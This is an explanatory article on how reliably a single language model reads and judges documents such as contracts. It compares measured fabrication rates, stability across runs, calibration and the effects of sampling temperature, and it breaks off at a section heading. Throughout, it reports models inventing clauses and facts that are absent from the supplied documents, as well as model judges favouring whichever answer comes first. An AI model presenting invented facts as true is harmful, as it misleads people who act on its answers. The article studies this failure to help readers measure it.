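# How reliable is a single language model when it judges documents in high-stakes cases?

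## What does it mean for a model's judgement of a document to be reliable?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People use them to answer questions about contracts, case files and reports, and sometimes to say who should win a dispute. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) note in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* that the range of legal products built on the leading models has grown quickly, and that other scholars have proposed ways for models to help judges decide cases or even to resolve disputes directly.

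A single-model judgement is an answer or verdict from one model that no second model or human has checked. Its average accuracy is only part of its reliability. A model can find every fact in a contract and still invent another. It can also return the same verdict twenty times and be wrong each time. These failures need different tests, and understanding how a model arrives at an answer makes them easier to tell apart.

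### From a document to an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A long answer takes hundreds of draws. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across the possible words, and at zero the program always takes the most probable word.

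In practice the units are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about three-quarters of an English word. A 40-page contract with 500 words per page therefore has 20,000 words, or roughly 27,000 tokens. Some models, known as reasoning models, generate hidden tokens before the visible answer.

A language model answers a question by continuing the text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that models train on a lot of text in which answers follow questions, so the most probable continuation of a question is an answer. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin". Developers strengthen this tendency with further training on instructions and responses. This works well for questions about a document when the document contains the words of the answer.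 When it doesn't, the most probable continuation may still be something that looks like an answer, and the basic procedure has no separate step that compares the finished sentence with the document.

A document can reach the model in two ways. The user can supply all of it if it fits within the model's context window, the limit on how many tokens the model can work with in one request. Or, in retrieval-augmented generation, a search step picks passages that seem relevant to the question, and the model answers from those. *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Shi, 2026), a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, gives the usual passage size as 200 to 300 tokens. At that size, the contract splits into roughly 90 to 135 passages. If the search step selects five of them, the model works from about a twentieth of the text.

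A model that sees only retrieved passages may miss a clause because the search step didn't return it, however well the model reads. Establishing that a clause is absent is even harder, because five passages without a discount clause are no evidence that the other hundred lack one. A model given the whole contract at least has the text it needs to determine whether the clause is there.

### One contract, three questions

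In an invented case, a buyer and a supplier sign a 40-page supply contract. Clause 7 sets 3 March as the delivery date and obliges the supplier to use "reasonable efforts" to meet it. The goods arrive on 24 March. A flood had closed a subcontractor's factory, and the supplier found a replacement after nine days but declined to pay for air freight. The buyer withholds payment, and each side accuses the other of breaking the contract. Someone gives the contract and the correspondence to a language model and asks it three questions.

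1. What delivery date did the parties agree?
2. What discount does the contract give the buyer for late delivery?
3. Did the supplier use reasonable efforts?

Anyone can check the answer to the first question by opening clause 7. The second question wrongly assumes that the contract contains a late-delivery discount, and the correct response is to point that out. Checking this takes longer because the reader has to go through all 40 pages, but two careful readers will reach the same result. Both questions have a clear ground truth, which is the answer a tester treats as correct when scoring a model.

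Researchers can create ground truth of this kind in bulk. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used templates to turn a database of invented entities and facts into documents. Because the database came first, every question had a known answer, and a program could score the replies without human annotators or a second model. Some questions asked for facts that a document contained. Others asked about optional details that a document lacked, like the missing discount, or about entities that appeared nowhere in the collection.

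No such database could settle the third question, because the contract does not define "reasonable efforts" and the facts give some support to each answer. The supplier found a replacement quickly, but it refused an expense that might have saved two weeks. Two competent lawyers could read everything correctly and still disagree.

To score a model on questions like this, a tester needs a ground truth, which usually comes from a court or human raters. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented, had a model condense each into facts and opposing arguments, and counted the party that won in court as the right answer. They did not expect any model to come near 100%, since the judges had split. One case turned on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary to serve the state interest".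 Models found that the restriction met this standard when they upheld it, and that it didn't when they ruled the other way. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis; the model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next.

So an error rate means different things for different questions. Giving the wrong delivery date is a mistake, but a model that sides with a dissenting judge disagrees with the panel's majority, which may or may not be a mistake. A score of 60% on such cases is therefore not evidence that the model misread the other 40%.

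### Four properties

Grounding is the ability to find and report what the supplied documents contain. A model fails at this if it gives 12 January, the date the parties signed the contract, as the delivery date. The same model might correctly report that the contract has no discount clause, and it might give the same wrong date in every run.

The second property is resistance to fabrication. A model fabricates when it gives a specific answer about something the documents do not contain. If it reports the right delivery date and adds that the buyer is entitled to 5% off for each week of delay, when the documents include no such term, it has good grounding but has still fabricated. People often call both kinds of error hallucination, a broad term for stating as fact something that the documents or the world do not support, but a model can avoid one kind and still make the other. Roig compared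 two models that were almost equally good at finding facts in about 32,000 tokens of text. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.47% of those questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.18%. When the text did not contain the answer, GLM fabricated one in 3.37% of cases and Llama in 49.50%. These are best-case figures, with each score taken at whichever temperature and hardware suited the model best, and both models are now old. Even so, the figures show that a test of grounding alone would have rated the two about equal. Roig suspects that resistance to fabrication depends on specific training, because the differences followed model families more closely than model size.

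Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability as the share of runs on an identical input that return the most common answer. If a model finds for the supplier in 14 of 20 runs and for the buyer in 6, its stability on that question is 70%. With only two possible verdicts, stability cannot fall below 50%. A model could report the delivery date and the missing discount correctly in all 20 runs and still split 14 to 6 on reasonable efforts. Stability does not cover how answers change when someone rewords the question or reformats the contract, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies as robustness.

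Stability matters even where nobody can prove which verdict is right. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge, James Shull, who decided a hard child custody case by tossing a coin; the state's Supreme Court permanently removed him from the bench. The coin toss was objectionable whichever way the coin landed. A supplier who loses only because of the day the model was run has much the same complaint.

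The last of the four is calibration, the match between the confidence a model attaches to its answers and the share of them that are correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) states the standard as "80% confidence should yield 80% success". Calibration is a property of many answers together, not of any single one. Suppose a model reads 100 contracts like this one, gives the correct delivery date in 90, and attaches 99% confidence to every answer. Its answers are reasonably well grounded and it has invented no clauses, but it is overconfident, and the ten people who received a wrong date had no warning. On the third question, calibration has the same problem with ground truth, because 80% confidence that the supplier used reasonable efforts can only be tested against a court or panel whose view the tester has agreed to count as correct.

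Calibration is also distinct from stability, which is how consistent a model's answers are over many runs. Stated confidence applies to only one answer, so a model that judges the same document 20 times can give one answer 14 times and the opposite answer 6 times, while stating 95% confidence every time.

### Stable and wrong

Stability is the easiest of the four to measure because it needs no ground truth. Anyone can run the same question twenty times and count how often the most common answer appears. If the question has a single right answer, the share of runs that return it cannot be larger than the share that return the most common answer, so a stability of 70% means that accuracy on that question is at most 70%. But accuracy can be zero even when stability is 100%, as with the model that reports the signing date in all 20 runs.

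Experiments show that a model can score consistently without scoring accurately, though most of them tested models that grade other models' answers, not models that read contracts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models by having each score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and were 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain the gap. The study is clear evidence of this problem, but a poor guide to its size in a leading model, because the models it tested were small and the answers they graded came from a very weak one.

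Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on choosing the better of two answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on a measure of agreement with themselves across repeated runs, but their choices also depended markedly on the order of the answers. The first-placed answer should win half the time when every pair appears in both orders; for these two models its share differed from half by 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points. The researchers point out that a model that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. In the supply dispute, a model that favours whichever party's letter comes first in the file could give the buyer the same verdict on every run. Several of the stronger models had almost no such bias, so a particular model has to be tested to find out whether it has it.

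Steadiness across runs is also not a sign of a more capable model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports how consistent 12 models were over five runs each at temperature zero, deliberately leaving out whether their judgements were correct. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.54%, and the small Gemma2 9B was steadier than the larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

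### High stakes and a single model

Rabanser and colleagues draw their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and they consider how severe failures are as well as how common. They deliberately leave severity out of their overall reliability score, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. They study AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, but the same reasoning applies to judging documents.

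Here, a judgement is high-stakes when a mistake would do serious harm, when it would be hard to reverse, and when the result binds someone who can't check it. The same question can be high-stakes or not, depending on how the answer is used. If the buyer's clerk asks for the delivery date to fill in a calendar, a wrong answer can be fixed by spending a minute rereading clause 7. If the buyer terminates the contract because of that answer, the supplier may have lost its main customer before anyone opens the document. And if both sides have agreed to accept the model's verdict on reasonable efforts, a supplier without a lawyer has little way to find out whether another run would have given the opposite verdict.

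A "single" model judges a document without a second model reviewing its answer or a lawyer or clerk reading the contract before acting. The term still allows a search step that selects passages, because that step gives no verdict, and the hidden reasoning that some models generate before they answer, because the same model produces it. Running one model many times and taking the majority verdict is an added but limited check. It can resolve a 14 to 6 split between runs, but if the model consistently gives the signing date by mistake, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

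## How often do models invent facts about documents they have been given?

The most direct evidence comes from Roig, who gave 35 models documents and asked, among other things, about facts that the documents did not contain. When the documents totaled about 32,000 tokens, slightly more than the supply contract, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of those questions, and the middle-ranked model invented answers to about 26%. Other published error rates range from below 1% to above 70%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the tests count as an error.

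### Questions about things that are not there

Roig tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The documents described invented entities, so no model could have learned the answers in training, and new documents can replace any that leak.

The questions came in twelve types. Four asked for facts from a single document, and six required the model to combine several documents, for instance by counting or adding. The last two tested for fabrication by asking about unknown entities or about missing details, such as the late-delivery discount. The published fabrication rate combines these two types, which makes it less useful to people reviewing contracts, because they are more likely to ask about a missing clause than about a company that doesn't exist.

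Each model answered at four temperatures, with eight runs at each, and some models ran on more than one make of hardware. The study used 172 billion tokens, but more than 99% of them were input, mostly the same documents sent again with each new question. The total therefore reflects computing effort more than variety of text.

At 32,000 tokens, only seven of the 35 models fabricated answers to fewer than 10% of the trap questions, and only two stayed below 5%. Roig puts the typical rate for the leading group at 5–7%. The worst model, the small Granite 4.0 H Tiny, fabricated in 78.27% of cases. The table shows the lowest rate for each of seven models across all temperatures and hardware.

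| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

These figures make the models look better than a user should expect, because a user doesn't know in advance which settings will suit a model best, and the lowest of several results is partly luck. GLM 4.5 Air, the runner-up at 32,000 tokens, had its 3.37% fabrication rate on AMD hardware at temperature zero; on NVIDIA hardware at the same temperature, its rate was 5.70%. Qwen3 235B's rate differed by more than two percentage points between two servers of the same type. A gap of a percentage point or two between models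 in the table is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The software that runs a model may also affect how often it invents facts. At temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 6.35% of trap questions on NVIDIA servers and 14.38% on AMD servers. Roig suspects that an older version of the serving software on the AMD machines caused the gap, since no other model showed one like it and DeepSeek V3.1 didn't show it at 128,000 tokens. If so, two firms could install the same model and one could get twice as many fabricated answers because of its serving software.

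### Longer files

By the conversion used for the supply contract, 32,000 tokens is about 48 pages, 128,000 is about 190 and 200,000 is about 300. A single contract often fits in 32,000 tokens, while a case file with years of correspondence may need 200,000.

The lowest fabrication rate by any model rose from 1.19% to 3.19% to 10.25% across the three document lengths, and Roig stresses that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. But these figures come from different models. GLM 4.5 produced the first two and wasn't tested at 200,000 tokens, so its rate there is unknown. Only 11 models were tested at that length, including just one of the five that had stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens. That model, Qwen3 Next, produced the 10.25% figure, up from 7.04% at the shortest length, which is a much smaller increase than the lowest rates show.

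GLM 4.6 declined severely as its input got longer. At 32,000 tokens it fabricated as often as Qwen3 Next, and at 128,000 it still answered 86% of all questions correctly. At 200,000 tokens it fabricated answers to about 70% of the trap questions, and its grounding fell to 57.94%. Its successor, GLM 4.7, fabricated less often at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but its fabrication rate rose to 46.73% at 200,000. Testing either model at 128,000 tokens (about 190 pages) would have given little warning of its results at 200,000 (about 300 pages).

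A model can fabricate less often as its input gets longer and still become less accurate overall. Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell from 39.98% at the shortest length to 32.15% at 128,000 tokens, while its overall accuracy fell from 54% to 44%.

It isn't clear how much length itself contributes to the errors, because the longer inputs in these tests also contained more documents, and so more names and figures for a model to confuse with one another. One 300-page agreement might cause fewer errors than 300 pages of similar short contracts, or different ones. It is safest to test a model on files of the size and kind it will actually receive. The context window is only the amount of text a model accepts, which may be far more than it can handle well.

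### Why a good reader can still invent

Llama 3.1 70B's combination of about 90% grounding and about 50% fabrication looks contradictory only if both scores measure one skill called careful reading.

Grounding and fabrication are scored on separate sets of questions, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A program that always gave the most plausible answer it could find could score 100% on grounding, since every grounding question has an answer in the text, but it would also fabricate an answer to every trap question. A program that replied "the documents do not say" to everything would never fabricate, but it would never find a fact either. To do well on both, a model must find the relevant passage when there is one and report that the answer is missing when there isn't.

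Real models fall at many points between these extremes. Llama 4 Maverick and MiniMax M2.1 had similar grounding scores at 32,000 tokens, 96.73% and 98.21%, but Maverick fabricated in 28.08% of cases and MiniMax in 5.06%. Roig suspects that specific training explains this difference. That fits how these models work, because when a clause is missing, something has to make "there is no such clause" more probable than an invented answer.

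The evidence about the effect of training is indirect. Roig did not examine how the models were trained and relies on a rather loose pattern across model families. Within the GLM family, fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens ran from 1.19% for version 4.5 to 16.27% for the later 4.7. The Qwen3 models ran from 7.04% to 57.44%. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the largest did best, at 26.51%, but the smallest did better than the middle one. A buyer couldn't safely infer a new model's rate from its brand, its size or the previous version's record.

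If a lawyer tested Llama 3.1 70B by asking for ten facts from a familiar contract, the model would have a fair chance of answering all ten correctly. The lawyer would learn more by also asking about clauses that the contract lacks.

### Limits of the study

Roig, the study's only author, works at the company Kamiwaza AI and designed the test method, RIKER. No one has independently replicated the findings with another method. They are still worth considering, and automatic scoring against a database leaves less room for judgement than most tests do, but a single study from one company is weak evidence for exact rates.

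All the documents were in English and came from templates. Real contracts have definitions that change the meaning of later clauses, amendments that replace earlier ones, and schedules that contradict the main text. Template documents have few such difficulties, which probably makes their facts easier to find. But documents from the same template are also very similar, which may make them easier to mix up. So it's hard to say whether the rates would be higher or lower with real files.

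The choice of models also limits the findings. Roig ran the experiments around Christmas 2025 and included no closed models, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini series, which people can use only through the developer's service. We cannot assume that the figures apply to those models or to open-weight models released since. They do show that fabrication rates can differ more than tenfold between two models with similar grounding.

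### The legal research tools

The best-known figures for legal work are older and come from products that search for the law before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford (2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4, answering without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

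The study showed that retrieval reduced invented citations but that many remained, although vendors had promoted it as a cure. The study's rates describe products from 2024 and combine several kinds of failure. A tool's search could return the wrong case, or the tool could misread the right one or accept a false assumption in the question. Users therefore can't infer from these rates how often a current model will misreport a contract that it has in full.

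*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests from Google. One of them, FACTS Grounding, measures this more directly, since it supplies the document and does not involve searching. It uses real documents of up to 32,000 tokens from law, medicine, finance, retail and technology. People wrote the requests, which ask for long answers, summaries or rewritten versions, and each includes an instruction to use only the document.

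A response passes only if it properly addresses the request and every claim that needs support has it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o4 mini 29.3%. Even the best of these closed models failed on about a quarter of the requests, though one unsupported sentence in a long, otherwise accurate reply could count as a failure. Newer versions didn't always score higher, and GPT-5.1 was almost 20 points below GPT-5.

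### When models do the scoring

FACTS Grounding uses two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge each response, because it has no database of correct answers. The score is the average of their verdicts, minus a deduction for responses that dodge the request. Its reliability is therefore limited by how well the two models judge.

Cheng and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human raters on 320 responses. The judges' reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that the humans accepted 252 responses and rejected 68. GPT-5 rejected 69 of the responses that the humans accepted and accepted 22 of those they rejected. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the counts were 42 and 35. GPT-5 agreed with the humans on 72% of responses and Gemini on 76%. Accepting every response would have produced 79% agreement but caught no errors.

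On this sample, humans passed 79% of responses, while the judges passed 70% on average. A leaderboard score of 70% may therefore understate how often a human reader would find a response fully supported. How much it does so for any particular model is unknown, because the judges may be stricter with some writing styles than others.

Cheng and colleagues used two judges because models tend to favour their own output. Even so, models from the two companies that supplied the judges got the four best scores. Those models may just be good, and a simple preference for a company's own products would not explain why OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini had two of the lowest scores. The original version of the test, which Google DeepMind (2024) released with 1,719 examples, also had a judge from Anthropic.

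Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs another widely cited leaderboard. Each model summarizes a set of unpublished articles, and a detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1. The leaderboard reports the share of summaries that score below 0.5, which it counts as hallucinations. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but a summary with one small invention counts the same as a summary full of them if both score below 0.5.

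Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the company developed a second approach alongside the original leaderboard because current detection methods have limitations. The task also differs from Roig's, because a request for a summary directs the model to what an article contains. A model that writes faithful summaries could still fail Roig's trap questions, which ask about details that are absent, such as the missing discount.

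### What developers report

Developers publish error figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test made from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Testers checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce errors, and warns that the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. The test also covers factual mistakes of any kind, so although it is good evidence of progress between models, it is weak evidence of how often they invent facts about contracts they are given.

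The error rate for GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per response. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, 0.8% of the claims the model made in its thinking mode were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both figures come from prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use.

The question about the late-delivery discount has a false premise, and Anthropic's tests include questions with the same flaw. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent guide to the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports honesty rates of 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. On a separate test of general knowledge in 12 languages, Mythos Preview answered incorrectly 12.1% of the time. This rate was low partly because the model said it was unsure 55.2% of the time.

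Developers also decide whether to publish their models' hallucination rates. Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* contrasts Google's refusal with the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

### One reply, several error rates

Suppose a model writes a ten-sentence summary of the supply contract, with one claim in each sentence. Nine claims are correct, but the tenth wrongly says that the buyer gets 5% off for each week of delay. Counting by claim gives an error rate of 10%. The whole response fails under FACTS Grounding. Vectara's method counts a hallucination only if the detector scores the summary below 0.5. Roig's fabrication rate would not include the mistake, because nobody asked the model about a discount.

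If the model had written only "The delivery was late and there were some difficulties", it would have invented nothing, but FACTS Grounding would probably still fail the response for telling the user too little.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as an error | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | Answers questions about facts absent from the documents | Any specific answer | A program with a database |
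| Cheng and colleagues | Writes a long response from one document | One unsupported claim, or a response that misses the request | Two language models |
| Vectara | Summarises an article | A detector score under 0.5 for the summary | A detection model |
| OpenAI | Replies in conversations that users had flagged | Any factual error, or a repeat of the flagged one | The developer's evaluation |
| Magesh and colleagues | Researches a legal question | A false statement of law or a citation that does not support the claim | Human legal experts |

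These rates can't be converted into one another. GLM 4.5's 1.19% comes from short questions with a known answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate of about 26% comes from long responses in which a single error counts as a failure, so the two figures don't show that GLM is the more reliable reader. Comparing models on the same test is safer, as long as the gap between them is larger than the noise.

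### From one question to a whole file

People seldom ask a single question about a file, and small rates add up. If a model fabricates an answer to a fraction *p* of questions about absent facts, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through *n* such questions without an invention is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one invention is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

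If a model from the leading group, with a rate of 6%, answers ten questions about things that a contract doesn't contain, it has a 94% chance of handling each one correctly. Its chance of handling all ten correctly is 0.94 to the tenth power, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one invention. For GLM 4.5, with a rate of 1.19%, that chance is 11%, and for a model with a rate of 25%, it is 94%. To keep the risk for ten questions under 5%, a model would need a rate of about 0.5% per question, less than half the lowest rate that Roig measured.

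Independence is a strong assumption, because the ten questions concern the same contract and go to the same model. Suppose the 6% is an average over equal numbers of well-organised contracts, on which the model never invents an answer, and messy ones, on which it does so 12% of the time. The chance of at least one invented answer in ten is then 72% for a messy contract and zero for a well-organised one, or 36% overall. In the most extreme case, where the model invents either all ten answers or none, the chance is only 6%. The average is 0.6 invented answers per contract in all these cases, so when errors cluster, fewer contracts are affected, but each affected contract has more invented answers on average.

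The same calculation helps explain why tests that score whole responses produce such high failure rates. If each of the 20 claims in a response had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 26% of responses would contain at least one unsupported claim. That is roughly Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on FACTS Grounding, although some of its failures will have come from judging errors and incomplete responses.

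The number of invented facts also depends on how many questions ask about facts that aren't in the document. Suppose a reviewer asks a model 100 standard questions about a contract, and 20 of them concern clauses it doesn't have. At its best-case rates, MiniMax M2 would invent about 1.3 clauses. Its grounding score of 97.32% implies about two wrong answers on the 80 clauses that do exist, so it would misreport more clauses than it invented. Llama 3.1 70B would invent about ten clauses and misreport about eight. A reviewer who checked each answer against the clause the model cited would find the misreported ones fairly quickly, but ruling out an invented clause may mean reading the whole contract.

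## Does a lower sampling temperature reduce hallucination?

Most experiments with temperatures between 0 and 1 have found little change in average accuracy. A lower temperature makes a model give its most probable answer more often, which reduces errors only where that answer is right. Guides to using language models often recommend a low temperature for factual work, but Renze and Guven (2024) point out in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that these guides rarely cite evidence.

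### The formula

To apply a temperature, written *T*, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T* and then divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to one again:

new probability of token *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ (*p*₁^(1/*T*) + *p*₂^(1/*T*) + …)

Renze and Guven write the formula with the raw scores that the program turns into probabilities. Dividing those scores by *T* has the same effect.

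Suppose a question about the supply contract has two possible one-token answers, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4. At *T* = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2, so the program squares both numbers to get 0.36 and 0.16, then divides each by their sum, 0.52. This raises the probability of A to 0.69. At *T* = 0.25 it is 0.84, and it approaches 1 as *T* approaches 0. At *T* = 2 it falls to 0.55.

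Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the error rate from 40% to 31% if A is right, but raises it from 60% to 69% if A is wrong. At zero, the model is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second. Lowering the temperature adds no information about the contract and doesn't change the model's original probabilities. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that serving software typically reports these probabilities whatever the temperature. Someone who runs a model at zero may therefore still be able to see that the winning answer had a probability of only 0.6.

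The overall effect depends on how often the favoured answer is right. If it is right on seven out of ten questions like this one, lowering *T* from 1 to zero raises expected accuracy from 54% to 70%. If it is right on five, expected accuracy is 50% at every temperature. If it is right on three, the same change lowers expected accuracy from 46% to 30%.

### Longer answers

Most answers take many tokens, and the program applies the formula separately to each one. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains that lowering the temperature favors likelier next tokens more strongly, regardless of how each token affects the ones after it.

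This can reverse the effect of lowering the temperature. Suppose someone asks what late-delivery discount the supply contract gives, when it gives none. The model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to no discount, 0.25 to 5%, 0.20 to 10% and 0.15 to 2%. The correct answer is the most probable, although the three invented discounts have a combined probability of 0.60.

If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature makes the correct one more likely. But suppose the model answers in a sentence, and the correct sentence begins with "No" while all three invented ones begin with "The". The first token then has a 0.60 probability of being "The" and a 0.40 probability of being "No", so a lower temperature makes "The" more likely, and every answer that begins with "The" gives an invented discount.

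| Temperature | Fabrication rate, one-token answers | Fabrication rate, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 84% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% |

Karan and Du (2025) make the same point with a two-token example in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They propose a sampling method that favours whole answers with the highest overall probability. That would help in the discount example, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* finds that existing approximations of the method are inaccurate on realistic computing budgets. The method also can't help when the most probable whole answer is wrong.

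Lowering the temperature also has an advantage in long answers, because a single odd token can spoil everything after it. Suppose that at each step the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a sensible token and 0.01 to one that would ruin the answer. At *T* = 1, a 300-token answer has only about a 5% chance of avoiding every bad token. At *T* = 0.5, the chance is about 97%. This example exaggerates the danger, since models often recover from an odd word, but it shows why a small change in temperature could matter more in a long report than in a one-word answer. We can't tell from the formula alone which effect is larger in practice.

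### Roig's comparison

Renze and Guven ran one of the first systematic tests of temperature, with nine models that are now old. They gave GPT-3.5 a multiple-choice exam of 1,000 questions, with ten attempts at each question, and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. At 0, the model tended to get a question right on every attempt or on none. At higher temperatures its results on individual questions were more mixed, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out over the whole exam.

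Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 using documents. Across 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) and the lowest fabrication rate in 42 (47%).

At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was only about two percentage points. Even that overstates the effect, because the best and worst of four noisy scores would differ even if temperature had no effect. A few models were more sensitive to temperature. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy varied by 7.89 points, and at 128,000 tokens GLM 4.6's score on questions that combined several documents varied by 11.87. But the choice of model mattered far more. At 32,000 tokens, the most accurate model scored over 70 points higher than the least accurate.

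Roig also claims that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The evidence is that one of the three higher temperatures had the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 cases, while temperature zero had the lowest in 42. But this compares three settings with one. If all four were equally good, zero would have the lowest rate by chance in about a quarter of the cases, or 22 or 23. It did so in nearly twice as many, so the table does not show that raising the temperature helps.

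Roig's table doesn't show that lowering the temperature helps either. At temperature zero, a model's eight runs give nearly the same answers, so averaging them is little better than using one run. At higher temperatures, the answers vary more and the average of eight runs is steadier. The less steady score at zero is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of the four. In the extreme case, the three higher settings would have almost identical scores and zero would land above or below all of them at random, so it would come first half the time without being any better. The table counts only how often zero came first, and knowing how often it came last would help show whether it is better. The 90 cases also include many of the same models several times, so they are not 90 independent tests.

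A fairer test would choose one higher temperature in advance and compare its average fabrication rate with the rate at zero. Roig does report that DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose with temperature, from 6.35% to 8.43% on NVIDIA hardware at 32,000 tokens, and from 7.71% at zero to 9.79% at 1.0 on AMD hardware at 128,000 tokens. Lowering the temperature seems to have helped this model a little, but both differences are about two percentage points, no larger than the difference between the two identical servers that ran Qwen3 235B.

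### Endless repetition

Temperature had a much clearer effect on how often replies failed to end. Roig measured this by counting replies that hit the maximum output length, and attributes them to models repeating themselves or generating text indefinitely. These failures were rare with 32,000-token inputs but became more common with longer ones, and they were almost always most frequent at temperature zero.

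| Model and input length | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.4 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| MiniMax M2.1, 128,000 tokens | 2.96% | 1.22% | 0.42% | 0.37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

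GLM 4.7 gave endless replies 48 times as often at temperature zero as at 1.0. The ratio is this large partly because such replies were very rare at 1.0, and the absolute difference was about two and a half percentage points.

According to Roig, a model at temperature zero keeps repeating a phrase once that phrase has become the most probable continuation. At a higher temperature, the model will sooner or later sample a less probable token and break the loop.

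This hardly matters for the 40-page supply contract, but it might for a 300-page case file. A reply that repeats one sentence until it reaches its length limit is less dangerous than an invented discount, because a reader will notice it. A firm that processes thousands of files without reading every reply could still miss it. Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. A repetition penalty might allow a lower temperature, but the study did not test one.

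### Other experiments between 0 and 1

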